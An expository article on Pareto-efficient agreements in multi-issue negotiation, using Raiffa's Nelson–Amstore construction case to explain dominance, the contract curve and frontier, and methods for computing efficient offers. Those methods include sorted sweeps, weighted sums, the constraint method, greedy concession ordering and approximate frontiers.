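# Pareto-efficient agreements in multi-issue bargaining, and how to find them when the partner's preferences are uncertain

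## What makes an offer Pareto efficient when several issues are negotiated together?

An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other available agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off. When a bargain covers several issues, such as the price, design and completion date of a building, the parties can sign an inefficient agreement without noticing. They may meet in the middle on each issue even though a different combination of terms would have suited both of them better. Checking for such a combination requires scoring whole contracts from each party's side.

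### Issues, offers and values

An issue is one matter to settle, with a list of possible levels. An offer is a complete proposed deal, with one level chosen for every issue. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, Raiffa strongly advises the parties to jointly list the issues and levels before bargaining, and he calls the result a template.

One of Raiffa's cases illustrates a template. Nelson, who runs a construction firm, is negotiating with Amstore, a retail chain, to build a new store. The price can be $10,000, $10,500, $11,000, $11,500 or $12,000. The design can be basic or improved, and the work can take any whole number of days from 20 to 26. That makes 5 × 2 × 7 = 70 possible offers. Nelson wants a high price, the basic design and plenty of time, and Amstore wants the opposite on all three.

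Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera (2012), in *Mediation with Incomplete Information*, describe each party's preferences with an additive value function:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the level that offer x sets on issue j, and vⱼ is the value of that level to the party, from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The weight wⱼ is the share of the party's total value that depends on issue j, and a party's weights sum to 1. Research on software negotiators commonly uses the same function, including *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025). An issue's weight depends on the range of levels being negotiated. If the price could only move between $11,000 and $11,100, its weight would be small, however much both sides care about money.

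Nelson's weights are 0.6 for price, 0.2 for design and 0.2 for time. Amstore's are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplying weight by value, and then by 100 to get rid of the decimals, gives these scores:

| Issue | Level | Nelson | Amstore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (thousand dollars) | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| | 10.5 | 25 | 60 |
| | 11 | 40 | 45 |
| | 11.5 | 55 | 25 |
| | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| Design | Basic | 20 | 0 |
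| | Improved | 0 | 10 |
| Time (days) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| | 21 | 8 | 19 |
| | 22 | 12 | 18 |
| | 23 | 15 | 16 |
| | 24 | 17 | 12 |
| | 25 | 19 | 7 |
| | 26 | 20 | 0 |

A party scores an offer by adding up three numbers. The next table shows the totals for all 70 offers, with Nelson's before the slash and Amstore's after it. The offer numbering follows Sarabando and colleagues and runs from left to right along each row.

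| Offers | Price, design | 20 days | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 10, improved | 0/100 | 8/99 | 12/98 | 15/96 | 17/92 | 19/87 | 20/80 |
| 8–14 | 10, basic | 20/90 | 28/89 | 32/88 | 35/86 | 37/82 | 39/77 | 40/70 |
| 15–21 | 10.5, improved | 25/90 | 33/89 | 37/88 | 40/86 | 42/82 | 44/77 | 45/70 |
| 22–28 | 10.5, basic | 45/80 | 53/79 | 57/78 | 60/76 | 62/72 | 64/67 | 65/60 |
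| 29–35 | 11, improved | 40/75 | 48/74 | 52/73 | 55/71 | 57/67 | 59/62 | 60/55 |
| 36–42 | 11, basic | 60/65 | 68/64 | 72/63 | 75/61 | 77/57 | 79/52 | 80/45 |
| 43–49 | 11.5, improved | 55/55 | 63/54 | 67/53 | 70/51 | 72/47 | 74/42 | 75/35 |
| 50–56 | 11.5, basic | 75/45 | 83/44 | 87/43 | 90/41 | 92/37 | 94/32 | 95/25 |
| 57–63 | 12, improved | 60/30 | 68/29 | 72/28 | 75/26 | 77/22 | 79/17 | 80/10 |
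| 64–70 | 12, basic | 80/20 | 88/19 | 92/18 | 95/16 | 97/12 | 99/7 | 100/0 |

Each party can also walk away and take its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). The value of that alternative is the party's reservation value, and it refuses any offer worth less. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for AI language models, calls the value of a deal above the reservation value the party's surplus. If another job would be worth 50 points to Nelson, offer 39 gives him a surplus of 25, and he turns down every offer in the first three rows of the table.

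### Dominance and efficiency

In Sarabando and colleagues' account of the case, Nelson and Amstore exchange proposals and settle on offer 44, with a price of 11.5, the improved design and 21 days. It is worth 63 points to Nelson and 54 to Amstore. Offer 39, with a price of 11, the basic design and 23 days, is worth 75 to Nelson and 61 to Amstore. They could gain 12 and 7 points respectively just by changing the terms of the contract.

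One offer strictly dominates another if both parties prefer it, as they prefer offer 39 to offer 44. It weakly dominates the other if it is at least as good for both parties and better for at least one. A feasible offer is Pareto efficient if no other feasible offer dominates it, even weakly. When every offer is plotted with Nelson's value on one axis and Amstore's on the other, the efficient offers form the outer edge of the cloud of points, called the Pareto frontier.

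The word "weakly" matters for a few offers. Offer 8 (price 10, basic, 20 days) gives Nelson 20 and Amstore 90, and no offer in the table gives both of them more. But offer 15, which raises the price to 10.5 and improves the design, gives Nelson 25 and Amstore the same 90, because Amstore loses 10 points on price and gains 10 on design. Someone who looked only for strict dominance would keep offer 8, even though offer 15 is better for Nelson and no worse for Amstore.

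With a finite list of offers, every inefficient offer has at least one efficient offer that dominates it. Start from the inefficient offer and move to one that dominates it. If that one is itself inefficient, move again. Each move leaves neither party worse off and at least one better off, so the path can never return to an earlier offer, and on a finite list it has to stop. It can only stop at an efficient offer. (Working out the whole frontier for Nelson and Amstore is a separate job, and with 70 offers a small one.)

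### Where the joint gains come from

Suppose Nelson and Amstore had already agreed on the basic design and 23 days, and only the price remained. The five prices would give Nelson 35, 60, 75, 90 and 95, and Amstore 86, 76, 61, 41 and 16. Each price increase helps Nelson and hurts Amstore, so no price dominates another and all five are efficient. This is usually the case when two parties divide a single good. Raiffa describes it as claiming a larger part of a fixed-size pie.

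The economist Francis Edgeworth had already worked out the one-issue case in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He pointed out that the parties' interests conflict only between their two favourite points. If Nelson's ideal completion time were 26 days and Amstore's 20, both would gain by shortening a 30-day contract. Between 20 and 26 days, any change that helps one party hurts the other.

When only the price could change, offer 11 (a price of 10, the basic design and 23 days) was efficient, worth 35 to Nelson and 86 to Amstore. Once the design can change too, offer 11 is no longer efficient, because raising the price to 10.5 and improving the design gives offer 18, which is worth 40 to Nelson and still 86 to Amstore. The better design compensates Amstore for the higher price.

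Adding issues does not by itself create room for joint gains. Suppose two parties give the issues the same weights but want opposite things on each one, so that a level worth v to party A is worth 1 − v to party B. Their totals then add up to 1 for every possible offer. Any gain for A is an equal loss for B, so every offer is efficient, however many issues there are. *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises* (Kersten and Noronha, 1998) proves a general version of this result: if both parties' values are linear and their interests are directly opposed at even one point, every feasible offer is efficient.

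Unequal weights break the deadlock. Let A's weights on two issues be a₁ and a₂, and B's be b₁ and b₂. A gives up an amount s of value on issue 1 and receives an amount t on issue 2. A's total changes by a₂t − a₁s, and B's by b₁s − b₂t. Both changes are positive exactly when

a₁/a₂ < t/s < b₁/b₂

Whenever A cares relatively less about issue 1 than B does, both can gain by trading concessions at some rate. They can keep trading until one issue reaches the end of its range. This is why, as Kersten and Noronha note, the efficient offers in the linear case without direct opposition all lie on the boundary of the feasible set. Splitting every issue down the middle, which many people would consider the reasonable compromise, is therefore inefficient in this case.

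Nelson's ratio of price weight to design weight is 0.6/0.2 = 3, and Amstore's is 0.7/0.1 = 7. Nelson should therefore give ground on price and take it back on design. The switch from offer 44 to offer 39 includes this trade:

| Change | Nelson | Amstore |
|---|---|---|
| Price from 11.5 to 11 | −15 | +20 |
| Design from improved to basic | +20 | −10 |
| Time from 21 to 23 days | +7 | −3 |
| Total | +12 | +7 |

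The last change comes from how each party's scores vary within the time issue, since both give time a weight of 0.2. Going from 20 days to 23 gains Nelson 15 points and loses Amstore only 4, while going from 23 to 26 gains Nelson 5 more points and loses Amstore 16. An analyst who replaced both sets of time scores with straight lines would see a gain of 3.3 points a day for one side and an equal loss for the other, and would conclude that moving the date could create no joint gain. Kersten and Noronha warn against treating curved values as linear in this way, which leaves the analyst unable to tell efficient offers from inefficient ones.

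According to Raiffa, joint gains come mainly from differences in how the parties evaluate the template. Disagreement about what matters is therefore more useful for creating joint gains than the common ground negotiators often look for.

### The contract curve and the frontier

One can draw the set of efficient agreements on axes that show contract terms, such as price and days, or on axes that show how much each party values an offer. Kersten and Noronha call the set of efficient offers the contract curve and the corresponding set of value pairs the Pareto frontier. For Nelson and Amstore, the offer "price 10.5, basic design, 23 days" is on the contract curve, and the point (60, 76) is on the Pareto frontier.

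The contract curve is the older idea, and the name is Edgeworth's. He imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday, with two quantities to agree on, the wages and the amount of labour. He then asked where the two would stop adjusting the terms. They go on as long as some small change raises both utilities. They stop where, in whatever direction they step, one gains only if the other loses. Writing P for one party's utility, Π for the other's, and x and y for the two quantities, he derived the condition

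(∂P/∂x)(∂Π/∂y) − (∂P/∂y)(∂Π/∂x) = 0

An indifference curve joins the contracts that a party finds equally good. At these stopping points, the two parties' indifference curves touch without crossing. Edgeworth added that touching is necessary but not sufficient, because the curves also touch where both parties want to move in the same direction and so would not stop.

In an example from Kersten and Noronha's paper, a union and management negotiate over salary and the number of widgets workers must produce before a bonus starts. The union finds five packages equally good, but management does not: $5,100 with 1,200 widgets, $5,200 with 1,800, $5,600 with 2,700, $6,100 with 3,500, and $6,600 with 4,200. Suppose, for illustration, that management would pay 50 cents more in salary for each widget added to the threshold. Moving from the first package to the second costs management $100 for widgets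 worth $300 to it. The next step costs $400 for widgets worth $450. The step after that costs $500 for widgets worth only $400, so management would stop at $5,600 with 2,700 widgets. The other four packages are dominated because they give the union the same value and management less. Moving along one party's indifference curve to the package that is best for the other party finds one point on the contract curve. Repeating this for every level of the first party's value traces out the rest.

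Edgeworth also saw that the curve does not determine which agreement the parties will reach. Its usable part runs between two end points. At each end point, one party does no better than it would without a contract. Between them, Crusoe and Friday want to move in opposite directions along the curve. Edgeworth regarded this as the characteristic evil of bargaining without competition, because it can lead to deadlock.

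Doubling or squaring all of Nelson's scores would move every point on the frontier except the one for offer 1, which is worth 0 to him. But the list of efficient offers would not change, because Nelson would still rank the 70 offers in the same order.

### What efficiency leaves open

Efficiency therefore doesn't depend on how a point of Nelson's value compares with a point of Amstore's. Many other measures do, including the sum of the two scores. Offers 25 and 39 both total 136, the highest in the table. Doubling Nelson's scores raises offer 39 to 211 but offer 25 to only 196. Both offers are efficient on either scale.

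The two kinds of measure are easy to confuse, partly because authors use "efficiency" for both. Zhu and colleagues report efficiency as the sum of the parties' surpluses divided by the largest possible sum. With both reservation values set to zero, the agreed offer 44 scores 117/136, or 0.86. Offer 1, which gives Amstore everything it wants, scores only 100/136, or 0.74, but it is Pareto efficient and offer 44 is not. A sum is a sensible measure when payoffs are in money or in units that both parties accept as comparable, but a sum below the maximum does not show whether a deal is Pareto efficient.

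Offer 1 also shows that an efficient offer need not be fair. It gives Nelson 0 points and Amstore 100, yet it is efficient because any change that helps Nelson hurts Amstore. Offer 70, which gives Nelson 100 points and Amstore 0, is efficient too. Choosing a fair offer on the frontier requires a principle other than efficiency.

An efficient offer also doesn't have to be better for both parties than the deal they already have. Offers 25 and 26 are efficient, with values of 60/76 and 62/72. Compared with offer 44, they would give Amstore 22 and 18 points more, but Nelson, who gets 63 from offer 44, would lose 3 points or 1. He has no reason to accept either, even if they are efficient. Sarabando and colleagues make the same distinction when they consider what a fully informed mediator would propose. Offer 25 has as high a total as offer 39, but only offer 39 is better for both parties than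 their provisional deal.

An offer can improve on another for both sides and still be inefficient. Six of the 70 offers (27, 28, 37, 38, 39 and 40) dominate offer 44. Both sides gain by moving from offer 44 to offer 28 (price 10.5, basic, 26 days), which gives them 65 and 60, but both would gain more from offer 37, which gives them 68 and 64.

Reservation values determine which offers the parties would accept, but not which offers dominate others. In *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change* (2026), a job candidate and a human-resources manager negotiate four issues with five levels each, which gives 625 possible outcomes. Both start with an outside option worth 35 points. Partway through, the experimenters raise one party's option to 50. That party can now turn down deals it would have accepted before, so the range of acceptable agreements shrinks. The same deals remain Pareto efficient,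 because the value of each deal to each side has not changed.

### When the values of issues do not add up

The definitions of dominance and efficiency apply however a party values offers. The additive function is an extra assumption that holds only under preferential independence, which means that how a party ranks the levels of some issues doesn't depend on the levels fixed for the others. Amstore's scores meet this condition. For example, the improved design is worth 10 points to it whether the store takes 20 days or 26.

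Often the condition fails. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, consider additive models too simple for many real negotiations, and give the example of a buyer who is choosing from several items. Item 1 alone is worth 7 to this buyer and item 2 alone is worth 5, but the two together are worth only 7, because each partly replaces the other. In a formula, with x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 for an item bought and 0 for one left out, this part of the buyer's value is

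7x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₁x₂

No pair of separate scores for the two items can reproduce the last term. Each item costs the seller 2. Under an additive model, the buyer's value for the pair would be 12 and the joint gain would be 12 − 4 = 8, so selling both items would look best. The true joint gain is 7 − 4 = 3, against 7 − 2 = 5 for item 1 alone. If the parties have agreed on both items at some price, they can drop item 2 and take 1 off the price. The buyer gains 1 by paying less for the same value, and the seller gains 1 by saving 2 in costs while receiving 1 less. The deal for both items was therefore dominated.

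No finite weight can express a deal breaker, a term that a party will refuse whatever it gets in return, but one can delete the offers that contain it and score the rest as before. Interactions between issues are harder to handle. A party with additive values can find its own best offer by picking the best level of each issue in turn, but with interactions it may have to compare whole packages, and 50 yes-or-no issues allow more than 10¹⁵ of them. Sarabando and colleagues keep the additive form largely because it lets them use linear programming, and they expect their methods to work, with some adaptation, for functions that include products of issues.

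## How is the Pareto frontier found when both parties' preferences are known?

An analyst who has both parties' scores can compute the Pareto frontier before bargaining begins. Negotiators rarely have this much information, so Sarabando and colleagues treat the complete-information case as a benchmark. The calculation is still useful because methods for uncertain preferences repeat or adapt its steps.

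When the list of offers is short, the analyst can check them all. Divisible issues such as money allow shortcuts. With many indivisible issues, the exact frontier can be infeasible to compute, and the analyst may have to approximate it.

### Sweeping through a sorted list

Take the 70 offers open to Nelson and Amstore. Sort them by their value to Nelson, highest first, and where Nelson is indifferent put the better offer for Amstore first. Then go down the list and keep an offer only if it gives Amstore more than every offer above it. The sweep begins like this:

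| Nelson | Offer | Amstore | Amstore's best so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 0 | none | keep |
| 99 | 69 | 7 | 0 | keep |
| 97 | 68 | 12 | 7 | keep |
| 95 | 56 | 25 | 12 | keep |
| 95 | 67 | 16 | 25 | drop |
| 94 | 55 | 32 | 25 | keep |
| 92 | 54 | 37 | 32 | keep |
| 92 | 66 | 18 | 37 | drop |
| 90 | 53 | 41 | 37 | keep |
| 88 | 65 | 19 | 41 | drop |
| 87 | 52 | 43 | 41 | keep |

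Offer 65 drops out because offer 53 gives Nelson 90 points instead of 88 and Amstore 41 instead of 19. In general, a dropped offer always has an offer above it that is at least as good for both parties. Nothing can dominate a kept offer: everything above it is worse for Amstore, and everything below it is either worse for Nelson or equal for Nelson and no better for Amstore. (If two offers had exactly the same pair of scores, the sweep would keep only one of them.)

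The full sweep keeps 31 of the 70 offers:

| Price, design | Efficient completion times | Offers |
|---|---|---|
| 10, improved | 20 to 24 days | 1–5 |
| 10.5, improved | 20 to 24 days | 15–19 |
| 10.5, basic | 20 to 25 days | 22–27 |
| 11, basic | 21 to 26 days | 37–42 |
| 11.5, basic | 21 to 26 days | 51–56 |
| 12, basic | 24 to 26 days | 68–70 |

No efficient offer combines the improved design with a price of 11 or more. The provisional deal, offer 44, had both, so it would have been inefficient with any completion time.

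Comparing every pair of offers would take 2,415 comparisons, while the sweep looks at each offer once after sorting. Röglin (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization*, points out that this shortcut works only for two objectives. With a third party at the table, "the best so far" is no longer a single number, because one earlier offer may be best for the second party and another for the third. (Uncertainty about a party's weights also makes elimination harder, since one offer must then beat another under all the weights the party could have.)

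### Maximising a weighted sum

If values are additive, an analyst can find efficient offers without listing all the offers first. Choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and look for the offer x that maximises

λ·V_Nelson(x) + (1 − λ)·V_Amstore(x)

If λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the offer with the highest weighted sum is efficient, because any offer that dominated it would have a higher sum.

The sum of additive values splits into one part for each issue, so the analyst can pick the best level of each issue separately. With λ = 0.5, the seven completion times have combined scores of 20, 27, 30, 31, 29, 26 and 20 (before halving), so 23 days is best. The basic design scores 20 and the improved one 10, and prices of 10.5 and 11 tie for best at 85. The two winning offers are 25 and 39, and finding them required calculating 14 combined scores instead of 70. The saving grows quickly with the number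 of issues. Ten issues with seven levels each have only 70 levels to score, but more than 282 million possible offers.

The drawback is that the weighted sum never selects some efficient offers, whatever the value of λ. It selects offer 25 (60/76) for λ between 0.4 and 0.5, and offer 39 (75/61) for λ between 0.5 and about 0.57. It never selects offers 26, 27, 37 or 38, which the sweep kept and which lie between these two on the frontier.

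Offer 38, for example, gives Nelson 72 points and Amstore 63. It beats offer 39, which gives Nelson 3 more points and Amstore 2 fewer, only when λ is below 0.4. It beats offer 25, which gives Nelson 12 fewer points and Amstore 13 more, only when λ is above 0.52. No λ satisfies both conditions.

The reason is easier to see if Nelson and Amstore are negotiating over five identical stores. They could build four on the terms of offer 39 and one on the terms of offer 25. A store would then be worth an average of 72 to Nelson and 64 to Amstore, which is better than offer 38. The convex hull of the offers is the set of all such averages. Maximizing a weighted sum can single out only offers at the corners of the hull, because an average never has a higher weighted sum than the best offer in the mix. But with only one store to build, the parties can't sign a contract for the average, so offer 38 remains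 efficient.

The convex hull of Nelson and Amstore's payoffs has 12 corners on its efficient side: offers 1, 2, 3, 17, 24, 25, 39, 53, 54, 55, 69 and 70. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two parties' payoffs does not find the other 19 efficient offers.

### Setting a floor for one party

The constraint method can reach all 31. It maximises one party's value while guaranteeing the other a minimum:

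maximise V_Amstore(x) subject to V_Nelson(x) ≥ r

If r is 70, the answer is offer 38, the best offer for Amstore among those worth at least 70 to Nelson. You can find any other efficient offer by setting r to that offer's value to Nelson. Raising r step by step from 0 to 100 traces out the whole frontier.

The analyst has to break ties in favour of the party with the floor, or the result may not be Pareto-efficient. With r = 20, offers 8 and 15 both give Amstore 90 points, but offer 15 gives Nelson 25 and offer 8 only 20. The constraint must also be a minimum, not an exact target. Only offer 46 gives Nelson exactly 70 points, and it gives Amstore 51, which is 12 fewer than offer 38.

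The floor also makes the computation harder, because the analyst can no longer settle each issue separately. The more points Nelson gets from the price, the fewer he needs from the schedule, so the best completion time depends on the price, which it doesn't under a weighted sum.

### Which issue to concede first

That difficulty largely disappears when every issue is divisible and both parties' values are linear. *Generating Pareto-Optimal Offers in Bilateral Automated Negotiation with One-Side Uncertain Importance Weights* (Jazayeriy, Azmi-Murad and colleagues, 2012) studies this case. It treats each issue as a pie of size 1, so a seller who gets a share f leaves 1 − f to the buyer. The seller wants to keep a total value of θ and offer the buyer as much as possible.

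Let wᵢ be the seller's weight on issue i and w′ᵢ the buyer's. If the seller gives up an amount cᵢ of its own value on that issue, the buyer gains cᵢ × w′ᵢ/wᵢ. The seller's problem is therefore to

maximise Σ cᵢw′ᵢ/wᵢ subject to Σ cᵢ = 1 − θ and 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ wᵢ

Suppose the seller is conceding on issue k although it could still concede on issue i, where the ratio of its own weight to the buyer's is lower. If it moves a small amount δ of its concession from k to i, its own total stays the same and the buyer gains δ(w′ᵢ/wᵢ − w′ₖ/wₖ), which is positive. The seller should therefore concede as much as it can on the issue with the lowest wᵢ/w′ᵢ before moving to the next lowest. Jazayeriy and colleagues call this ratio the greedy ratio. The same rule solves the fractional knapsack problem, in which the way to fill a bag with the most valuable mix of powders is to take the powder worth the most per kilogram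 first.

In their example the parties negotiate over price, delivery and warranty:

| Issue | Range | Seller's weight | Buyer's weight | Seller's weight ÷ buyer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1 to 14 days | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Warranty | 3 to 24 months | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Price | $100 to $250 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.50 |

The seller's favourite contract is $250, 14 days and 3 months, which is worth 1 to the seller and 0 to the buyer. Suppose the seller will give up 0.2. Under the greedy rule, it first concedes everything on delivery, which lowers its own value by 0.15 and raises the buyer's by 0.3. It then gives up the remaining 0.05 on warranty, which raises the buyer's value by another 0.06. The resulting offer is $250, 1 day and 7.2 months, worth 0.36 to the buyer. If the seller instead gave up the same 0.2 by cutting the price to $200, the buyer would gain only 0.13.

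If the seller keeps conceding in this order, it moves along the frontier from (1, 0) to (0.85, 0.3), where it has given up all of delivery, then to (0.6, 0.6), where it has also given up all of warranty, and finally to (0, 1). The frontier is straight between these corners. Each party gets 0.6 at the corner (0.6, 0.6), compared with 0.5 if they split every issue equally.

In this example, the seller concedes first on the issue it cares about least, but only by coincidence. If the buyer's weights on price, delivery and warranty were 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55, the seller should concede on delivery last, even though it would still care about delivery least.

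Jazayeriy and colleagues also prove that the buyer's greedy order is the reverse of the seller's, since the buyer's ratios are the seller's turned upside down. This buyer should start from its own favourite contract and concede on price first. The two parties then move along the same frontier from opposite ends. With n issues there are n! possible orders of concession, which is more than 3.6 million for ten issues, and unless two ratios are equal only one of them is greedy. (A party that does not know the partner's weights can sometimes work out the order from the offers it receives.)

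They leave discrete issues to future research, but the same idea works step by step on the Nelson and Amstore scores. Start from Amstore's favourite, offer 1, and list every single-step concession Amstore can make. Then sort the steps by how much Amstore loses for each point Nelson gains:

| Amstore's concession | Amstore loses | Nelson gains | Loss per point gained | New offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
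| 20 to 21 days | 1 | 8 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 21 to 22 days | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Price 10 to 10.5 | 10 | 25 | 0.40 | 17 |
| Improved to basic design | 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 24 |
| 22 to 23 days | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 25 |
| Price 10.5 to 11 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 39 |
| Price 11 to 11.5 | 20 | 15 | 1.33 | 53 |
| 23 to 24 days | 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 54 |
| 24 to 25 days | 5 | 2 | 2.50 | 55 |
| Price 11.5 to 12 | 25 | 5 | 5.00 | 69 |
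| 25 to 26 days | 7 | 1 | 7.00 | 70 |

The steps pass through exactly the 12 offers that weighted sums can find. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to taking every step whose ratio is below λ/(1 − λ). (The sorting works here because the ratios rise within each issue, so no step comes before an earlier one on the same issue.)

Amstore can reach the other 19 efficient offers only by taking steps out of order. Suppose Nelson must get at least 70 points. The greedy steps give him 60 with offer 25 and then 75 with offer 39, which is more than he needs. If Amstore raises the price to 11 but keeps the schedule at 22 days, it reaches offer 38, which gives Nelson 72 and leaves Amstore 2 points better off than offer 39. Amstore has to look for a combination of steps that comes close to the target because the issues are indivisible; if they were divisible, it could stop partway through a step.

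### Curved values and the tangency condition

The greedy rule assumes a party's loss per unit stays constant across an issue. When values are smooth but curved, each party's exchange rate between issues changes as the terms change, and the parties should keep trading until their rates are equal. Kersten and Noronha use this condition to test whether any proposed contract is Pareto-efficient. The test applies when the set of feasible contracts is convex, meaning any mixture of two feasible contracts is also feasible, and both value functions are concave, meaning successive improvements bring constant or diminishing gains.

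Let ∇V(x) be the gradient of a party's value at contract x, a vector that points in the direction in which its value rises fastest. A contract x\* in the interior of the feasible set is efficient if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions:

∇V₁(x\*) = −k∇V₂(x\*), for some k > 0

If they did not, some small change in the terms would improve the contract for both parties. At the boundary of the feasible set, such a change may exist but be infeasible. The condition there is

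α∇V₁(x\*) + β∇V₂(x\*) = n

where n is a vector pointing straight out of the feasible set and α and β are positive. It means that any direction that helps both parties leads out of the feasible set.

Kersten and Noronha prove the result with the constraint method. They hold one party's value at or above its level at x\*, maximise the other's, and apply Lagrange's standard conditions for a constrained maximum. Their statement also allows α or β to be zero, but then, as with offer 8, another contract may be better for one party and just as good for the other, even though none is better for both.

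Their union and management case shows how the test works. They fit the union's value with the formula

15 + 0.5 × (s − 3.902/(5.596 − w))

where s is the salary in thousands of dollars and w is the bonus threshold in thousands of widgets. Adding one widget to the threshold costs the union as much as losing 3.902/(5.596 − w)² dollars of salary. Suppose again that management would pay 50 cents for each extra widget. The two rates are equal when (5.596 − w)² = 7.804, which gives a threshold of about 2,800 widgets. This holds at any salary, so the parties can settle the threshold first and then bargain over salary alone. Comparing the union's five equivalent packages had pointed to nearly the same place, 2,700 widgets.

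Now suppose the factory cannot set the threshold above 2,000. At that point an extra widget costs the union 30 cents and is worth 50 cents to management. Both would gain from trading a higher threshold for a higher salary, but the threshold cannot go any higher. Contracts at 2,000 widgets are therefore efficient even though the two indifference curves cross there. The greedy rule also produces boundary contracts, since it pushes all but at most one issue to the end of its range.

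### Many issues and indivisible items

Calculus doesn't help when an issue is discrete, such as a choice between a basic and an improved design. As issues are added, the full list of offers soon becomes too long to check. Twenty issues with seven options each make about 8 × 10¹⁶ offers.

If values are additive, the analyst can shorten the list by building offers one issue at a time. Röglin describes an algorithm that Nemhauser and Ullmann published in 1969 for the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses whole items to pack into a bag of limited capacity. After processing each item, the algorithm discards every partial selection that another dominates. This is safe because adding the same remaining items to both selections changes their totals by the same amounts.

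For Nelson and Amstore, price and design combine into ten partial packages. A price of 10 with the basic design gives 20/70, which is worse than the 25/70 from a price of 10.5 with the improved design. The improved design at 11, 11.5 or 12 is also worse than the basic design at a lower price. Only six partial packages remain, so adding the seven completion times leaves 42 offers to check instead of 70.

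The method is fast only if few partial packages survive. Röglin gives an example in which all of them do. Suppose two parties are dividing items worth 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on to each of them. Any gain for one party is then an equal loss for the other, so every division is efficient, and 30 items allow more than a billion divisions. He reports that in applications the number of efficient solutions usually grows only moderately. To explain the difference, he uses smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise to the numbers in a worst-case example. He proves that for a large class of problems the expected number of efficient solutions is then polynomial, meaning it stays below a fixed power of the size of the problem.

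Even testing whether a single deal is efficient can be difficult. Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences* for just two parties with additive values. To illustrate the proof, suppose party A holds a machine worth 11 to A and 11.5 to B. Party B holds four smaller items, which both parties value at 3, 5, 6 and 8. A trade that hurts neither party must exchange the machine for items worth between 11 and 11.5, and because the items have whole-number values, they must total exactly 11. The items worth 3 and 8 do, so the original division is inefficient.

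If the last item were worth 10, and the machine 12 to A and 12.5 to B, the parties would need items worth exactly 12 to improve on the division. No combination of 3, 5, 6 and 10 adds up to 12, so the division is efficient. In both cases, testing the deal means checking whether B's items can be split into two groups of equal value. With 40 items, there are about a trillion combinations.

This testing problem is coNP-complete. If a deal is inefficient, anyone shown a better one can verify that quickly. But no known algorithm settles every case quickly, and one that did would also lead to fast solutions for many other problems that researchers believe are intractable. *Three New Complexity Results for Resource Allocation Problems* (2008) had already proved the problem coNP-complete for groups of agents with additive values.

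With a fixed number of parties, this difficulty arises only when the values have many digits. Aziz and colleagues give an algorithm that adds one item at a time and records every pair of totals the parties could have reached. If both parties score deals in whole points from 0 to 100, there are at most 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs. Fifty issues with seven levels each allow more than 10⁴² offers, but combining each level with each recorded pair takes fewer than four million additions.

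Finding an efficient deal is also much easier than finding one that both parties would accept. Giving each item to the party who values it more is efficient because it maximises the sum of their values, but it may leave one party with almost nothing. Aziz and colleagues show that, even with two parties, finding an efficient deal that leaves neither worse off than before is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. With additive values, then, the weighted sum is easy to maximise but misses some efficient offers, while the constraint method can reach them all but is hard to carry out.

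When an item's value to a party depends on what else that party holds, even the sum of the parties' values is hard to maximise. Bu and Tao (2026), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, prove this for two parties, even when an extra item never adds more than one point to a party's value. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a division of items. Each statement in the puzzle becomes a pair of items, one for "true" and one for "false". The first party gets a single point, and only if it holds at least one item from every pair and its items satisfy all the puzzle's conditions. The second party gets a point for each pair from which it holds at least one item. If the second party starts with everything, the parties can raise the total only by taking one item each from every pair, with the first party's items solving the puzzle. All the scores are small whole numbers, so rounding them would not make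 the problem easier.

### Approximate frontiers

A negotiator may not care about differences of a few per cent. *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* (Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2000) defines an approximate frontier as a set of offers such that, for any feasible offer, the set contains one from which switching would multiply neither party's value by more than 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, neither party could gain more than 10% by switching. For Nelson and Amstore, the six offers 3, 17, 24, 38, 51 and 54 are then enough. Offer 39 is not in the set, but moving to it from offer 38 would raise Nelson's value by only 4% and would lower Amstore's.

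They prove that a small approximate frontier always exists. With two parties, we can divide Nelson's scale into bands that each run from some value to 10% above it, such as 1 to 1.1 and 1.1 to 1.21. We then keep the offer in each band that is best for Amstore. Any other offer in the band gives Amstore no more and Nelson at most 10% more. Going from 1 to 100 takes 49 bands, and going from 1 to a million takes 145, however many issues there are. Offers worth nothing to Nelson need one extra band. The number of offers needed grows quickly with more parties. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (2008) gives a bound proportional to (4m/ε)^(d−1), where d is the number of objectives and m grows with the number of digits in the values.

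A small set can exist and still be hard to find. According to Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, an analyst can compute one efficiently if and only if, given a target value for each party, the analyst can efficiently either find an offer that meets all the targets or establish that no offer exceeds them all by a factor of 1 + ε. For linear values, they show that this is possible whenever an exact search is fast for small numbers. Recording the pairs of totals is such a search, so additive scores on indivisible issues allow an efficient approximation to any chosen accuracy.

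Even a small shortfall can prevent a deal if it takes a party below its reservation value. *One-Exact Approximate Pareto Sets* (2019) studies approximations that allow no loss in one objective. Keeping Amstore's best offer in each of Nelson's bands produces such an approximation, because only Nelson can lose value.

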